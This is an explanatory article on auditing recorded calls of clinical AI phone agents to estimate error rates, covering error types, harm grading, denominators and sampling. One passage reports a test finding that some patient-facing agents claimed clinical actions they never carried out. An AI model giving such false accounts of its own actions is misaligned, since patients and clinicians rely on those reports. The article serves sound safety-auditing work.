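# Estimating the Error Rate of Clinical AI Phone Agents by Auditing Live Calls

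## What a retrospective audit of clinical AI calls is

A retrospective call audit is a review of phone calls that an AI system has already held with real patients. Clinicians read or listen to some of these calls and count the errors. They use that count to estimate how often the system errs across all its calls, most of which nobody reviewed.

Clinical AI call agents are AI systems that talk with patients by telephone for a clinical purpose. Some follow a fixed script. Newer ones run on large language models, which *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) describes as producing new sentences to fit what the patient has just said. Developers can check every line of a script before launch, but not every sentence a language model will produce, which is a large part of why people review the calls afterwards.

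A review of old calls is an audit only if it produces an error rate. The AMA's *How AI clears the way for colonoscopy screening* reports that Atlantic Health, an American hospital group, searches its AI colonoscopy calls for questions the designers had not foreseen, such as whether patients can wear their dentures. This helps improve the agent but gives no error rate.

### What the agents do, and how widely

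One common task is follow-up after surgery. Dora, an agent from the Oxford company Ufonia, rings patients about three weeks after a cataract operation and asks about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters. It labels each call "no concerns identified" or "potential concerns", and a clinician reads the summary before discharging anyone. *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) covers its use at two English hospital trusts. Of 1,580 eligible patients, 1,358 answered, 1,213 finished the call, and Dora's process cleared 767.

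Patients' answers are harder to predict in medication checks. In *200 Million Patient Interactions Later*, a talk about Hippocratic AI's agents, Muppalla (2026) played a demonstration in which the agent asked whether a patient had stopped taking nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, as instructed. The patient was still taking it because the replacement prescription was unavailable. The agent referred the patient to the primary care doctor for advice instead of improvising a treatment plan.

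An AI phone agent that gives no clinical advice can still make a serious clinical error. A patient who calls to move an appointment may mention chest pain, and the agent may fail to notice that the call is no longer just about scheduling. Adams and colleagues put scheduling in the lowest of their three risk tiers, and medical advice and triage in the highest. Amazon's agents take booking and refill calls, give no clinical advice and transfer urgent concerns to staff, according to the company's account in Kayser (2026), *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*. Such agents can still make this kind of error.

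As of late 2026, health systems use these agents at scale. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending the agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites. In the pilot, the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a technical report from Hippocratic AI, that an agent at WellSpan Health, in Pennsylvania and Maryland, held nearly 2 million conversations in 13 months. Muppalla put Hippocratic AI's total at 200 million interactions and more than 60 health systems.

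Those figures come from a vendor, and an interaction is not necessarily a finished conversation. The WellSpan agent tried to give 11,000 women their normal mammogram results, reached 5,019 of them and completed the conversation with 2,734. Most audits start from the number of connected calls, here 5,019, which counts every call that a person answered, whether or not the conversation was completed.

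### One call, from dialling to verdict

The following call is invented. Mr Harris, 68, is at home five days after a knee replacement. His hospital's AI phone agent calls at 10 a.m. and gets no answer. It tries again at 4:40 p.m. and he picks up, which makes this a connected call. The system starts an audio recording, and speech-recognition software produces a transcript during the call.

The agent says it is an AI, checks the patient's name and date of birth, and asks about pain, fever, the wound and his blood-thinning tablets. His answers raise no concerns. When the agent asks whether there is anything else, he says his calf has been tight since yesterday. After a knee replacement, this can be the first sign of a blood clot, and somebody should examine him the same day. The software transcribes "calf" as "cuff". The agent takes this to mean his compression stocking, suggests loosening the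 top, and ends the call. Its summary describes a good recovery and no concerns.

Small slips of hearing like this are a known hazard. Muppalla gave the examples of "now" turning into "no" and "five" into "fine".

The call produces a recording, a transcript, the summary, the outcome label and a log showing that the agent did not transfer the call. Real systems produce similar records. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes Dora, whose software writes a structured report that a fixed algorithm marks Pass or Fail for a clinician to review.

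Two months later the hospital audits that month's calls. A computer picks 1,000 of the 40,000 connected calls at random, including Mr Harris's. Two nurses review his call separately. The first reads the transcript, which says "cuff", finds the agent's reply sensible for that complaint, and marks no error. The second plays the recording, hears "calf", and marks a missed urgent symptom. A physician then listens and settles the disagreement, a step known as adjudication. The physician rules it a harmful error, because a patient who followed the agent's advice could have left a clot untreated.

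Mr Harris mentioned the leg to his physiotherapist, had a scan, and was fine. The error still counts as harmful, because a harmful error is one that reviewers judge could injure the patient if acted on, whether or not injury followed.

This hospital counts calls, so it records this as one reviewed call with a harmful error, and the false summary does not add to the total. Another hospital might count each wrong statement, or look only at calls where a patient reported an urgent symptom, and it would get a different rate from the same recordings.

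### From a sample to a rate

The 40,000 connected calls are the population, the whole set that the hospital wants to know about. The 1,000 reviewed calls are the sample. The estimate is the hospital's best figure for the population, based on the sample. If the reviewers find harmful errors in 4 of the 1,000 calls, the estimate is 0.4%, or about 160 calls that month.

A population of calls is also specific to a period and a software version. For example, Hippocratic AI's published audit figures are for Polaris 4, but Pennic (2026) reported in *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* that the company has since announced a newer system.

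The estimate can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error comes from which calls happen to be sampled. Another 1,000 calls, picked in the same way, might have contained two harmful errors, or seven. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, which is a fault in the method that pushes results in one direction. If both nurses had worked from transcripts alone, they would have passed Mr Harris's call and probably most others in which the software misheard a symptom. Their estimated error rate would have been too low even if they had read the transcripts of all 40,000 calls.

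A confidence interval indicates how much random error an estimate may contain. For 4 errors in 1,000 calls, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%, or roughly 40 to 410 calls a month. The "95%" means that if the hospital drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The calculation doesn't account for bias, so an audit whose reviewers miss errors can produce an interval of the same width as an audit with careful reviewers.

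When there are few calls, reviewers can check all of them. *Voice AI supports pre-procedural cardiac calls* reports that an agent at Mount Sinai in New York made 1,606 calls to patients awaiting a heart procedure, and a nurse checked every encounter. In the first 806 calls, six incorrect or unsupported answers, including a wrong callback number, left calls incomplete. Checking every call removes sampling error but not the reviewers' own mistakes, and it seems impractical at WellSpan's volumes. Hippocratic AI used a sample to audit one narrow task, the forms that its agent fills in during a call. People rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of live calls, the same fraction as in the invented audit.

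### Three other kinds of evidence

Before an agent speaks to any patient, clinicians can test it by calling it and playing the part of a patient. Mukherjee and colleagues report that more than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 such calls to Hippocratic AI's agents. Testers can simulate a heart attack as often as the developers like, know what the agent should do, and put nobody at risk, whereas an auditor might review thousands of real calls without finding a single heart attack. Test calls therefore suit decisions about whether to launch. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) describes a hypothetical Somali-language follow-up service in which a missed red flag could block deployment even if average performance was good.

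Test calls cannot measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the testers choose the mix of problems. The testers also describe symptoms unusually well. A nurse playing Mr Harris knows that the calf matters and will probably say so clearly. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly note that live calls include background noise, indirect answers and switches of language that tidier data leave out.

Live supervision uses real patients and keeps a clinician on the line. *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of Dora this way. One of two ophthalmologists listened to each call, could take it over, and decided, without seeing Dora's decision, whether the patient needed further review. Dora identified 94% of the patients the doctors wanted to see again and cleared 86% of those they would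 have discharged. This method protects the patient and provides good evidence, because a doctor judges every call independently. It also takes up a clinician's time on every call. The analysis covered 202 patients, too few to estimate the rate of an error that occurs once in a thousand calls, and only 225 of the 767 suitable patients had joined the study. When a supervisor takes over a call, nobody learns what the agent would have said next.

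A cheaper arrangement calls the nurse in only when the software flags uncertainty. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, describes an outpatient trial of an audio chatbot that worked this way. In a retrospective review, the researchers identified 40 uncertain or potentially harmful replies, including six that had raised no alert at the time and were found only through the review.

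Incident reports can reveal a single disaster that a random sample of 1,000 calls would almost certainly miss. But a report depends on a patient or clinician noticing the problem, tracing it to a phone call and telling someone, and Mr Harris would have done none of that. Muppalla cited zero significant safety incidents in 200 million interactions but did not explain how the company looks for incidents, so a reader cannot tell how many would have gone unreported.

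Higham and colleagues also worked backwards from outcomes, but more systematically. They searched hospital records for patients whose treatment changed unexpectedly after a "no concerns" call, then replayed the recordings. They found four patients whose treatment had changed within two weeks of the call. One had a fragment of lens left in the eye. That patient had asked about sensitivity to light, and Dora had flagged the call, but a human checker at Ufonia relabelled it "no concerns". Anyone reading only the hospital record would have attributed the miss to the agent. This kind of search cannot find patients who went to a different hospital, or calls where the agent missed something but the patient came to no harm. An audit of randomly sampled calls can catch errors in both cases, if the error is audible in the call.

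### Where the method comes from

Clinicians were estimating error rates from old records long before AI agents existed. The best-known example is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991. Its investigators randomly sampled about 30,000 records of patients who had been in 51 New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened each record for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and physicians then read the records that had any. The investigators estimated that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2% to 4.2%. Call audits keep most of this design, including the random sample, the clinical judgement and the confidence interval around the estimated rate. Call recordings are a better source than hospital records in one respect, because they contain what people said rather than what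 staff wrote down. Call audits usually count errors that could have led to an injury, whereas the Harvard team counted the injuries themselves.

The other precursor is quality review on nurse telephone lines, where supervisors listen to a few of each nurse's recorded calls and score them against a checklist. These reviews are mainly for coaching, and they cover too few calls to show much about the service as a whole. Researchers have also tried to measure the safety of whole services. A 2011 systematic review by Linda Huibers and colleagues found that telephone triage outside office hours was safe, on average, for 97% of all patients who made contact and 89% of those with highly urgent problems. In studies where simulated patients presented high-risk problems, it was safe only 46% of the time. These figures come from different studies, so they are not exactly comparable. But because most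 callers are not seriously ill, a service can be safe for nearly all callers and still be unsafe for about one in nine patients with highly urgent problems.

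## Defining the error, the harm scale and the denominator

An auditor could count Mr Harris's call as one error or as four: the misheard "calf", the wrong advice, the failure to pass him to a clinician and the false summary. A hospital that chooses its counting rule after hearing such calls may unintentionally favour the rule that makes its agent look better. Before opening any call that counts towards the rate, auditors should therefore write down what counts as an error, how they will grade harm and which denominator they will use.

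Auditors need to hear some calls before they list the possible errors, because nobody can foresee every way an agent goes wrong. They should draw up the list from calls that the audit will not use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes this approach for written messages. Physicians and researchers first listed the discrepancies they had seen before. A language model then labelled 1,000 randomly sampled messages, proposing a new category whenever none fitted, and a physician reviewed the proposals. The team used those 1,000 messages only to build the list and measured error rates on others.

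### Five kinds of error

For a phone agent, a workable list has five entries:

- A wrong statement is something false or unsafe that the agent tells the patient, such as an incorrect dose.
- An omission is something the agent should have asked or said and did not, such as a question about bleeding for a patient on blood thinners.
- A missed escalation is a failure to pass the patient to a clinician when the patient needed one.
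- A needless escalation is a transfer to a clinician when the patient did not need one.
- A misheard value is a number, drug name or symptom that the system recorded differently from what the patient said.

Wrong statements include false claims about what the agent has done. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of patient-facing agents, found that some invented pharmacy details or claimed clinical actions without sending the command that would carry them out. A reviewer who hears "I've let your nurse know" can't tell from the recording whether it is true, so clinical auditors also need the log of what the system did. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a protocol for testing voice agents, has the tester look at this kind of log first, so a refund that the agent promised but never issued counts as a failure.

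Omissions are harder to count, because reviewers must first agree on what a good call contains. Without an agreed list, a strict reviewer can find something missing from almost any call. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of AI advisers that give in to caregivers' wishes, has two useful rules. First, advice from earlier in the conversation still stands unless the adviser withdraws or replaces it, so failing to repeat it is not an omission. Second, adding a warning does not make an inadequate plan adequate. If the agent had told Mr Harris to loosen his stocking and ring back if the leg got worse, it would still have made the error.

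Auditors have to count unnecessary escalations as well as missed ones, because an agent that transferred every patient would never miss an emergency but would be useless.

A misheard value often causes another error, and an auditor who counts both counts the same mistake twice. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, tested a Dutch version of Dora, the cataract follow-up agent. Two patients said they had floaters, but Dora did not register the answer and asked again, and both then said no. Each call is best recorded as one missed symptom, with mishearing noted as the cause.

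### Counting per call, per turn or per task

The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per call or per turn, where a turn is one stretch of speech by the agent. If an agent takes 30 turns in a typical call, four harmful errors in 1,000 calls are a rate of 0.4% per call but only about 0.013% per turn. The per-turn rate can help developers find weak points in the conversation, but it is of little use to a patient, who takes part in the whole call.

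A task is one job within a call, such as asking about pain. In their study of the first UK version of Dora, Meinert and colleagues reported results by task and by call. Dora misjudged 12 of 948 symptom assessments, or 1.3%. Its decision to discharge the patient or refer them for further review differed from the ophthalmologist's in 22 of 195 calls, or 11%, and 18 of those 22 were needless referrals. A reader who saw only the 1.3% would badly underestimate how often Dora and the ophthalmologist disagreed about what to do next.

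Auditors also need a rule for calls with several errors. They can count every error, count only the first, or grade the call by its worst. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* stops at the first inappropriate response and records its most serious plausible consequence. This method is simple, but it could miss a dangerous error in the fifth minute because of a trivial one in the first. If auditors count every error and treat them all as independent, the usual confidence interval will be too narrow, because one mishearing can produce five bad replies. For a rate per call, it seems best to grade each call by its worst error and keep the full list of errors separately for the developers.

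### Harm scales

A harm scale grades errors by severity, so that a wrong clinic opening time counts for less than a missed heart attack. A typical scale has five grades: correct, error without harm, minor harm, severe harm and death. Before using it, auditors must decide whether to grade actual harm (what happened to the patient) or potential harm (what could have happened). Mr Harris's call is an error without harm if they grade actual harm, but at least severe if they grade potential harm, because an untreated clot can travel to the lungs and kill.

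Measuring actual harm requires medical records as well as recordings. Higham and colleagues searched hospital records after Dora's calls and counted any extra appointment and any unexpected change in treatment other than lubricating drops. They reserved the label "serious risk of harm" for patients who needed an urgent procedure, such as laser treatment for a torn retina. Call audits usually grade potential harm instead, because records can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Some complications appear only after the call. Swelling at the back of the eye typically develops four to six weeks after cataract surgery, and Dora calls at three weeks. Records can also miss the potential harm of bad advice, because patients who receive it often seek help again and get it in time.

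Grading errors by potential harm leaves open whether the likelihood of that harm should count. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in online consultations, reserves its "high-risk harmful error" grade for mistakes that a patient is very likely to act on and that carry a relatively high chance of harm. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* grades the severity of the possible consequence, regardless of how likely it is. Most calf tightness after a knee replacement is not caused by a clot, so a reviewer following the first rule might give Mr Harris's call a lower harm grade than a reviewer following the second, even if both have the same medical knowledge.

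Reviewers' grades also vary because a recording leaves out much of the patient's history, and reviewers make different assumptions about what is missing. Knowing the outcome also influences their view of what the agent should have done. One remedy is to fix the grade in advance for each type of event, as *Inquesto Score* does on its five-level scale, but this removes clinical judgement along with the reviewer's discretion. A pause of more than three seconds reaches level three, which is enough to fail the whole call, so the share of failed calls under that protocol is not a rate of harm.

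NOHARM is a recent scale that still relies on judgement but is designed to control it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* to test AI advice on 100 cases adapted from real written consultations between doctors and specialists. They listed the plausible actions for each case, 4,249 in all, and three physicians separately rated every action from 1 to 9. Scores of 7 to 9 mean that the adviser should recommend the action, so leaving it out is a harmful omission. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that recommending the action is harmful. Scores of 4 to 6 carry no harm grade. The harm is mild for scores of 3 and 7, moderate for 2 and 8, and severe for 1 and 9.

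The three physicians' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, but within that range one physician could still call a harm mild and another severe. Wu and colleagues write that "severe harm attribution is inherently noisy", and they accept a severe grade only when all three physicians give it. Otherwise, they lower the grade by one step. This rule prevents a single reviewer who overrates harm from setting the grade, but it also lowers the count of severe errors. If each physician independently had an 80% chance of grading a truly severe error as severe, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

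In the version revised in 2026, advice from 24 AI systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing could have done so in 37%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, though the true share may be lower because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Even so, an audit that checks only what the agent said will probably miss much of the harm. The rates do not apply to phone agents, which do a different job and speak directly to patients.

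### Failures that a good average cannot offset

A high average success rate can hide critical failures. An agent that handles 990 of 1,000 calls perfectly but mishandles ten heart attacks has a success rate of 99%. Hussein proposes "non-compensatory safety gates" for medical voice systems, in which clinicians define critical failures in advance and an agent that falls short on them is not put into use, however well it does elsewhere. The proposal covers every stage from what the patient says to what the patient does next, including whether the software catches medically important speech, whether a human is actually available to take over, and whether the patient can understand the spoken advice and act on it.

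Hussein calls the framework an untested conceptual proposal and sets no universal numerical thresholds, so an auditor who borrows the idea has to choose them. A threshold of zero failures works badly because the result depends too heavily on how many calls are reviewed. An agent that makes one critical failure in every 2,000 calls would pass about 95% of audits that reviewed 100 calls but fail more than 99% of audits that reviewed 10,000. A fair gate therefore has to set a maximum failure rate, which requires defining a denominator.

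### Per call and per at-risk call

Suppose a hospital's agent handles 10,000 connected calls in a month. In 100 of them, the patient has a problem that needs escalation. The agent transfers 90 of these patients and misses 10. It also transfers 400 patients who don't need escalation.

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a call end in a missed escalation? | 10 of 10,000 connected calls | 0.1% |
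| If a patient needs escalation, how often does the agent miss it? | 10 of 100 at-risk calls | 10% |
| If a patient does not need escalation, how often does the agent transfer the call anyway? | 400 of 9,900 other calls | 4% |

The hospital needs the 0.1% to plan for the total burden, which at this volume is about ten patients a month who will need help and not get it. The 10% matters to someone with chest pain who is deciding whether to trust the agent, and to anyone comparing the agent with a nurse. Researchers often report sensitivity instead, which is 100% minus the 10%, or 90%. Subtracting the 4% from 100% gives the specificity, 96%.

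The per-call rate is the share of calls at risk multiplied by the error rate among them, in this case 1% times 10%, so it changes with the mix of calls. If the hospital gave the agent another 10,000 calls about appointment times, none from a patient with an urgent problem, the per-call rate would halve from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the agent would be no better at recognising an emergency. For the same reason, a low per-call rate on routine reminders is little evidence of how the agent would do on a nurse triage line.

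Which calls are at risk depends on the error. A dose can be misheard only in calls where the patient states one, which may be half of all medication calls. Calls in which a heart attack could be missed may be one in several thousand.

To calculate the miss rate, a hospital has to find the at-risk calls. The agent's log lists the 490 calls the agent transferred but doesn't flag the 10 it missed, so a hospital that took its denominator from the log would calculate a miss rate of zero. Reviewers can identify the at-risk calls by listening, but if they listened to a random sample of 1,000 calls, the 10% miss rate would be based on only about ten at-risk calls, including perhaps one miss.

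### The Dora studies

The studies of Dora avoid this difficulty because patients often need review after cataract surgery, or at least clinicians often judge that they do. In the UK study by Meinert and colleagues, the supervising ophthalmologists wanted to see 64 of 195 patients again. Dora cleared four of those 64, which is 2.1% of all calls, 3.4% of the 117 calls that Dora cleared and 6.3% of the at-risk calls. The published sensitivity of 94% comes from the last figure.

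| Study | Clinician's verdict came from | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meinert and colleagues, UK | Listening to the live call | 94% (85–98%) | 86% (79–92%) |
| Wanten and colleagues, Netherlands, week 1 | Hearing the recording | 100% (92–100%) | 79% (66–87%) |
| Wanten and colleagues, Netherlands, week 1 | A separate phone consultation | 100% (21–100%) | 42% (32–52%) |
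| Wanten and colleagues, Netherlands, week 4 | Hearing the recording | 94% (79–100%) | 78% (66–86%) |
| Hatamnejad and colleagues, Canada, week 1 | An optometrist's examination | 96% | 77% |

When doctors rang the four UK patients back, none needed further review, so these were misses by the study's definition but did no actual harm. No patient had a detached retina or an infection inside the eye, so the 94% provides no evidence about the most serious complications. Both supervising ophthalmologists had ties to Ufonia, though they judged blind. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* (2026), a narrative review, concludes that the results justify further clinical evaluation but not replacing ordinary follow-up visits everywhere.

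Results for single symptoms show how much an overall figure can hide. Dora's judgement about vision problems matched the ophthalmologist's in 98% of cases, largely because most patients had no vision problem. Only 12 did, and Dora missed four of them, giving a sensitivity of 67% (confidence interval 35% to 90%). *Safety And Efficacy Of An Automated Telephone Call For Post-Op Follow Up*, an earlier conference report on the same study by Lim, Higham and colleagues (2023), gave 79%. With so few affected patients, a few changed verdicts can move the rate that far.

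The denominator also left out some patients. Dora got no usable answer about vision from 12 of 199 patients, and the main analysis excluded missing answers. These exclusions matter because the software may be more likely to make mistakes with patients it cannot understand. When the researchers replaced the missing answers with statistical estimates, the results for vision and floaters became slightly worse.

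The Dutch study is the most instructive of the three, because Wanten and colleagues judged the same agent by several standards. Sensitivity against ordinary phone consultations was 100%, but only one patient had a real concern, so the interval runs from 21% to 100%. Specificity fell from 79% to 42% when the comparison changed from a clinician who heard the recording to one who held a separate consultation. A clinician who hears only the recording works from the same answers as Dora, including any poor ones.

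All the patients were also examined at four weeks, and four whom Dora had cleared, about 4%, needed an unexpected change in care. Three of them had no symptoms, and doctors found the problem only with a slit lamp, a microscope for examining the eye. The clinician who reviewed the recordings had also missed all four. An audit based on recordings would mark those calls as correct. That is a fair assessment of the agent's performance, but a hospital deciding whether to drop the examination would want to know about these patients.

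In the Canadian study by Hatamnejad, Somani and Tam, 272 of 326 patients answered and 161 completed the call. The 96% presumably applies only to completed calls, so it would leave out a patient with a painful eye who hung up halfway. An audit that counts connected calls would include that patient.

### An older example: nurses and doctors on the phone

Researchers studying human telephone triage met the same problems. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers et al., 2011) reports three average rates of safe triage, which rest on different amounts of evidence. The average was 97% for all callers (ten studies, 4,934 contacts, interval 96.5% to 97.4%), 89% for highly urgent patients (five studies, 1,266 contacts, interval 86.7% to 90.2%) and 46% for simulated patients (ten studies, interval 42.7% to 49.8%). Individual results in the simulated-patient studies ranged from 9%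 to 100%.

Despite their narrow intervals, the estimates were sensitive to which studies were included. Removing one outlying study raised the figure for urgent patients from 89% to 93%. The gap between real and simulated patients may also be partly due to how the right answer was chosen. Researchers fixed it in advance for the simulations, but experts often decided it afterwards for real calls, when an urgent problem often looks less urgent.

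Huibers and colleagues counted triage as unsafe only if it could harm a patient by underestimating urgency or failing to refer. They counted needless referrals as safe, although they acknowledged that enough of them can overload a service and delay care for others. Their review separately lists studies on errors, which had no common definition. In one study of a nurse line, 0.023% of calls had "risk incidents". In another, of an out-of-hours telephone service, 22% of calls could have threatened patient safety, and 3% involved errors with potentially serious consequences. Much of the almost thousandfold difference between 0.023% and 22% probably comes from what each team counted rather than from how safe the services were.

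## Choosing which calls to review

Even with clear definitions of error and harm, auditors can get very different error rates depending on which calls they review. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated calls, reports several checks of its own grading. Of 116 verdicts already suspected of being wrong, 44 (38%) were wrong. A separate audit of 72 calls, with passes and failures from each of twelve systems, found no wrong verdicts, and a review of 40 more calls found one.

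Financial auditors have a well-developed procedure for this problem. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) explains how to estimate wrongful Medicare payments from a sample of claims. CMS is the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Adapted to phone calls, the procedure has five steps:

1. Build the sampling frame, the list of calls from which the audited calls will come.
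2. Decide which calls to exclude, and write down why.
3. Choose a sampling design.
4. Draw the calls by a random rule, and record it so that somebody else can repeat the draw.
5. Log every selected call that reviewers could not assess.

### Building the frame

CMS calls the population the "universe" and distinguishes it from the frame. For Mr Harris's hospital, the universe is the month's 40,000 connected calls. Ideally, the frame lists each of these calls once, with its date, patient, site, script, software version and how it ended. The telephone system's log is usually the best starting point, because it has a row for every call that somebody answered. A folder of finished summaries leaves out calls that ended too early to produce one. At WellSpan, a frame of completed conversations would have left out nearly half of the connected mammogram calls.

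The resulting rate applies only to calls in the frame, as CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) makes clear for payment claims. Calls missing from the frame may contain more errors than the rest. Suppose that 2,000 of the 40,000 calls ended early and that 3% of these contained a harmful error, compared with 0.2% of the other 38,000. The calls that ended early would then account for 60 of the 136 calls with a harmful error. An audit of only the completed calls would put the rate at about 0.2%, when the true rate is 0.34%.

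### How calls and their errors go missing

*Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots* reports that about 12% of calls to a vaccination clinic's phone robot ended in an immediate hang-up. Some may have been nuisance calls, and others may have come from people who didn't want to talk to a robot. An auditor can reasonably treat immediate hang-ups as a separate group. Calls that end after two minutes are more worrying, because the line may have dropped just after the patient mentioned chest pain, or the patient may have given up on an agent that kept mishearing them.

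Evidence from human triage also suggests keeping short calls eligible for review. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of telephone triage in England, used hospital admission within 24 hours as a sign that a clinician might have underestimated a patient's urgency. The odds of such an admission were 1.66 times as high for calls of up to five minutes as for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. This pattern may not hold for AI agents.

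Some calls are also missing from the audit because patients refuse recording. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) examined software that listens to clinic visits and drafts the notes. Patients had to consent verbally, but the study did not record refusals, so we don't know how many patients refused or how they differed from the rest. In the Dutch Dora study by Wanten and colleagues, 57 of 168 suitable patients did not give consent. The study had already excluded people who could not speak Dutch and people with significant hearing or cognitive impairments, who are probably among the patients an AI agent is most likely to misunderstand.

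Storage limits can remove calls too. The vendor in the study by Harvey and colleagues deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days. Under that rule, auditors reviewing a call two months later, as at Mr Harris's hospital, would have no recording or transcript to check. Auditors should therefore draw the sample while the recordings still exist, or arrange for the vendor to keep them.

Calls that the agent transfers to a human are few but important. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Hippocratic AI's agents transferred 0.26% of connected calls immediately in August 2025. At that rate, the invented hospital would have about 100 such transfers in its 40,000 calls. Some phone systems, like the vaccination clinic's, stop recording at the transfer. The part before the transfer is still worth reviewing, because the agent may have asked a patient who could not breathe six more questions before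 transferring the call.

Leaving out transferred calls can also distort the miss rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, removing the 90 correct transfers would leave only the 10 misses and raise the miss rate from 10% to 100%. The 400 needless escalations would also go uncounted.

### Deciding what to exclude

Some exclusions only remove calls in which the error could not have occurred, such as wrong numbers, but others remove difficult calls. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, compared recorded calls handled by Danish general practitioners, nurses and other physicians. They excluded administrative calls and simple prescription renewals, but also calls with poor sound, language difficulties or an interruption. They also excluded patients who had called seven or more times in two weeks, because the staff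 could see medical notes that the assessors could not.

These exclusions make sense in a comparison between groups of staff, since the same rules apply to every group. In an audit of an AI agent, poor sound and language difficulties are likely causes of error, and excluding calls with these problems would make the agent look safer than it is. If reviewers can't assess them, the auditors should state that the published rate covers only clear calls in languages the reviewers speak.

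Medicare auditors may also exclude claims that somebody has already reviewed, to avoid duplicating work on payments. Doing the same in a call audit would be a mistake, since staff often review a call because something went wrong. Calls already under investigation should stay in the sampling frame, with the same chance of selection as similar calls.

### Choosing a design

The CMS guidance requires a probability sample, in which every item in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances do not have to be equal.

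| Design | How auditors pick calls | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every call has the same chance | The overall rate, and rates for common types of call |
| Stratified | A separate random draw from each group | The rate in each group, and the overall rate after weighting |
| Deliberately enriched | Suspicious calls have a higher chance, but every call has some chance | The overall rate after weighting, with more errors to study |
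| Convenience | Complaints, incident reports or calls that staff chose | A minimum number of errors and examples of what goes wrong, but no rate |

A simple random sample is the easiest to explain and needs no weighting, but it contains few calls of an uncommon type. If 10% of calls concern medication, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 100 of them. To review more of these calls, auditors can use a stratified sample with a quota for each stratum, such as 500 medication calls and 500 others. They should fix the quotas before they see any verdicts, so that the results can't influence which groups they review more heavily.

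An enriched sample concentrates on calls that seem likely to contain errors, such as ones where the patient asked for a human or the transcript contains the word "bleeding". Auditors can also use an automated rater to choose suspicious calls. They still need to review some unflagged calls to learn about the errors that the flags missed. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the data into strata and gives likely errors within each stratum a higher chance of selection. It proves that, under mild conditions, this combination has a lower average squared error than either method alone.

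Complaints and incident reports are convenience samples that miss many errors. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, checked whether hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems contained known cases of harm to Medicare patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing from these systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. If complaints about a phone agent lead to twelve confirmed errors, the agent therefore made at least twelve, but the total could be 15 or 1,500.

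Routine quality checks on human call handlers also select calls unevenly. SECAmb's *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025), the policy of an English ambulance trust, provides for a monthly audit of each person's calls. When live observation is impossible, auditors review five recordings from each person who is new, part-time or struggling, and three from everyone else. *Peer Review of calls/consultations for Quality Assurance* (2015) recommends reviewing at least 1% of each person's calls or four calls per quarter, plus four more for staff with "calls for concern". Both approaches are sensible for supervising people, but they overrepresent weaker staff, so the share of reviewed calls that fail is not the service's error rate.

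In some months, SECAmb auditors also randomly pick calls about one condition, such as chest pain. Those calls could be used to estimate the error rate for chest-pain calls, provided that the sampling frame includes calls in which the handler failed to recognise the chest pain.

### Drawing the calls and logging the gaps

Before drawing the sample, auditors should save a copy of the frame that nobody can change. A computer then puts the calls in random order, and the auditors take as many as they need from the top. CMS requires contractors to record the program, its algorithm and the seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random sequence. Anybody with the same frame, program and seed can reproduce the sample. The record also makes it harder to draw several samples and keep the one with the fewest errors.

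Some selected calls will be impossible to review, and replacing them can introduce bias. When a partial computer failure at one service made 194 recordings unavailable, Graversen and colleagues replaced them with random calls from the following week, matched by time of day and by weekday or weekend. This seems reasonable, because the failure was probably unrelated to how well staff handled the calls. Replacing an inaudible call with a clear one could bias the estimated error rate, because the poor sound may have caused an error.

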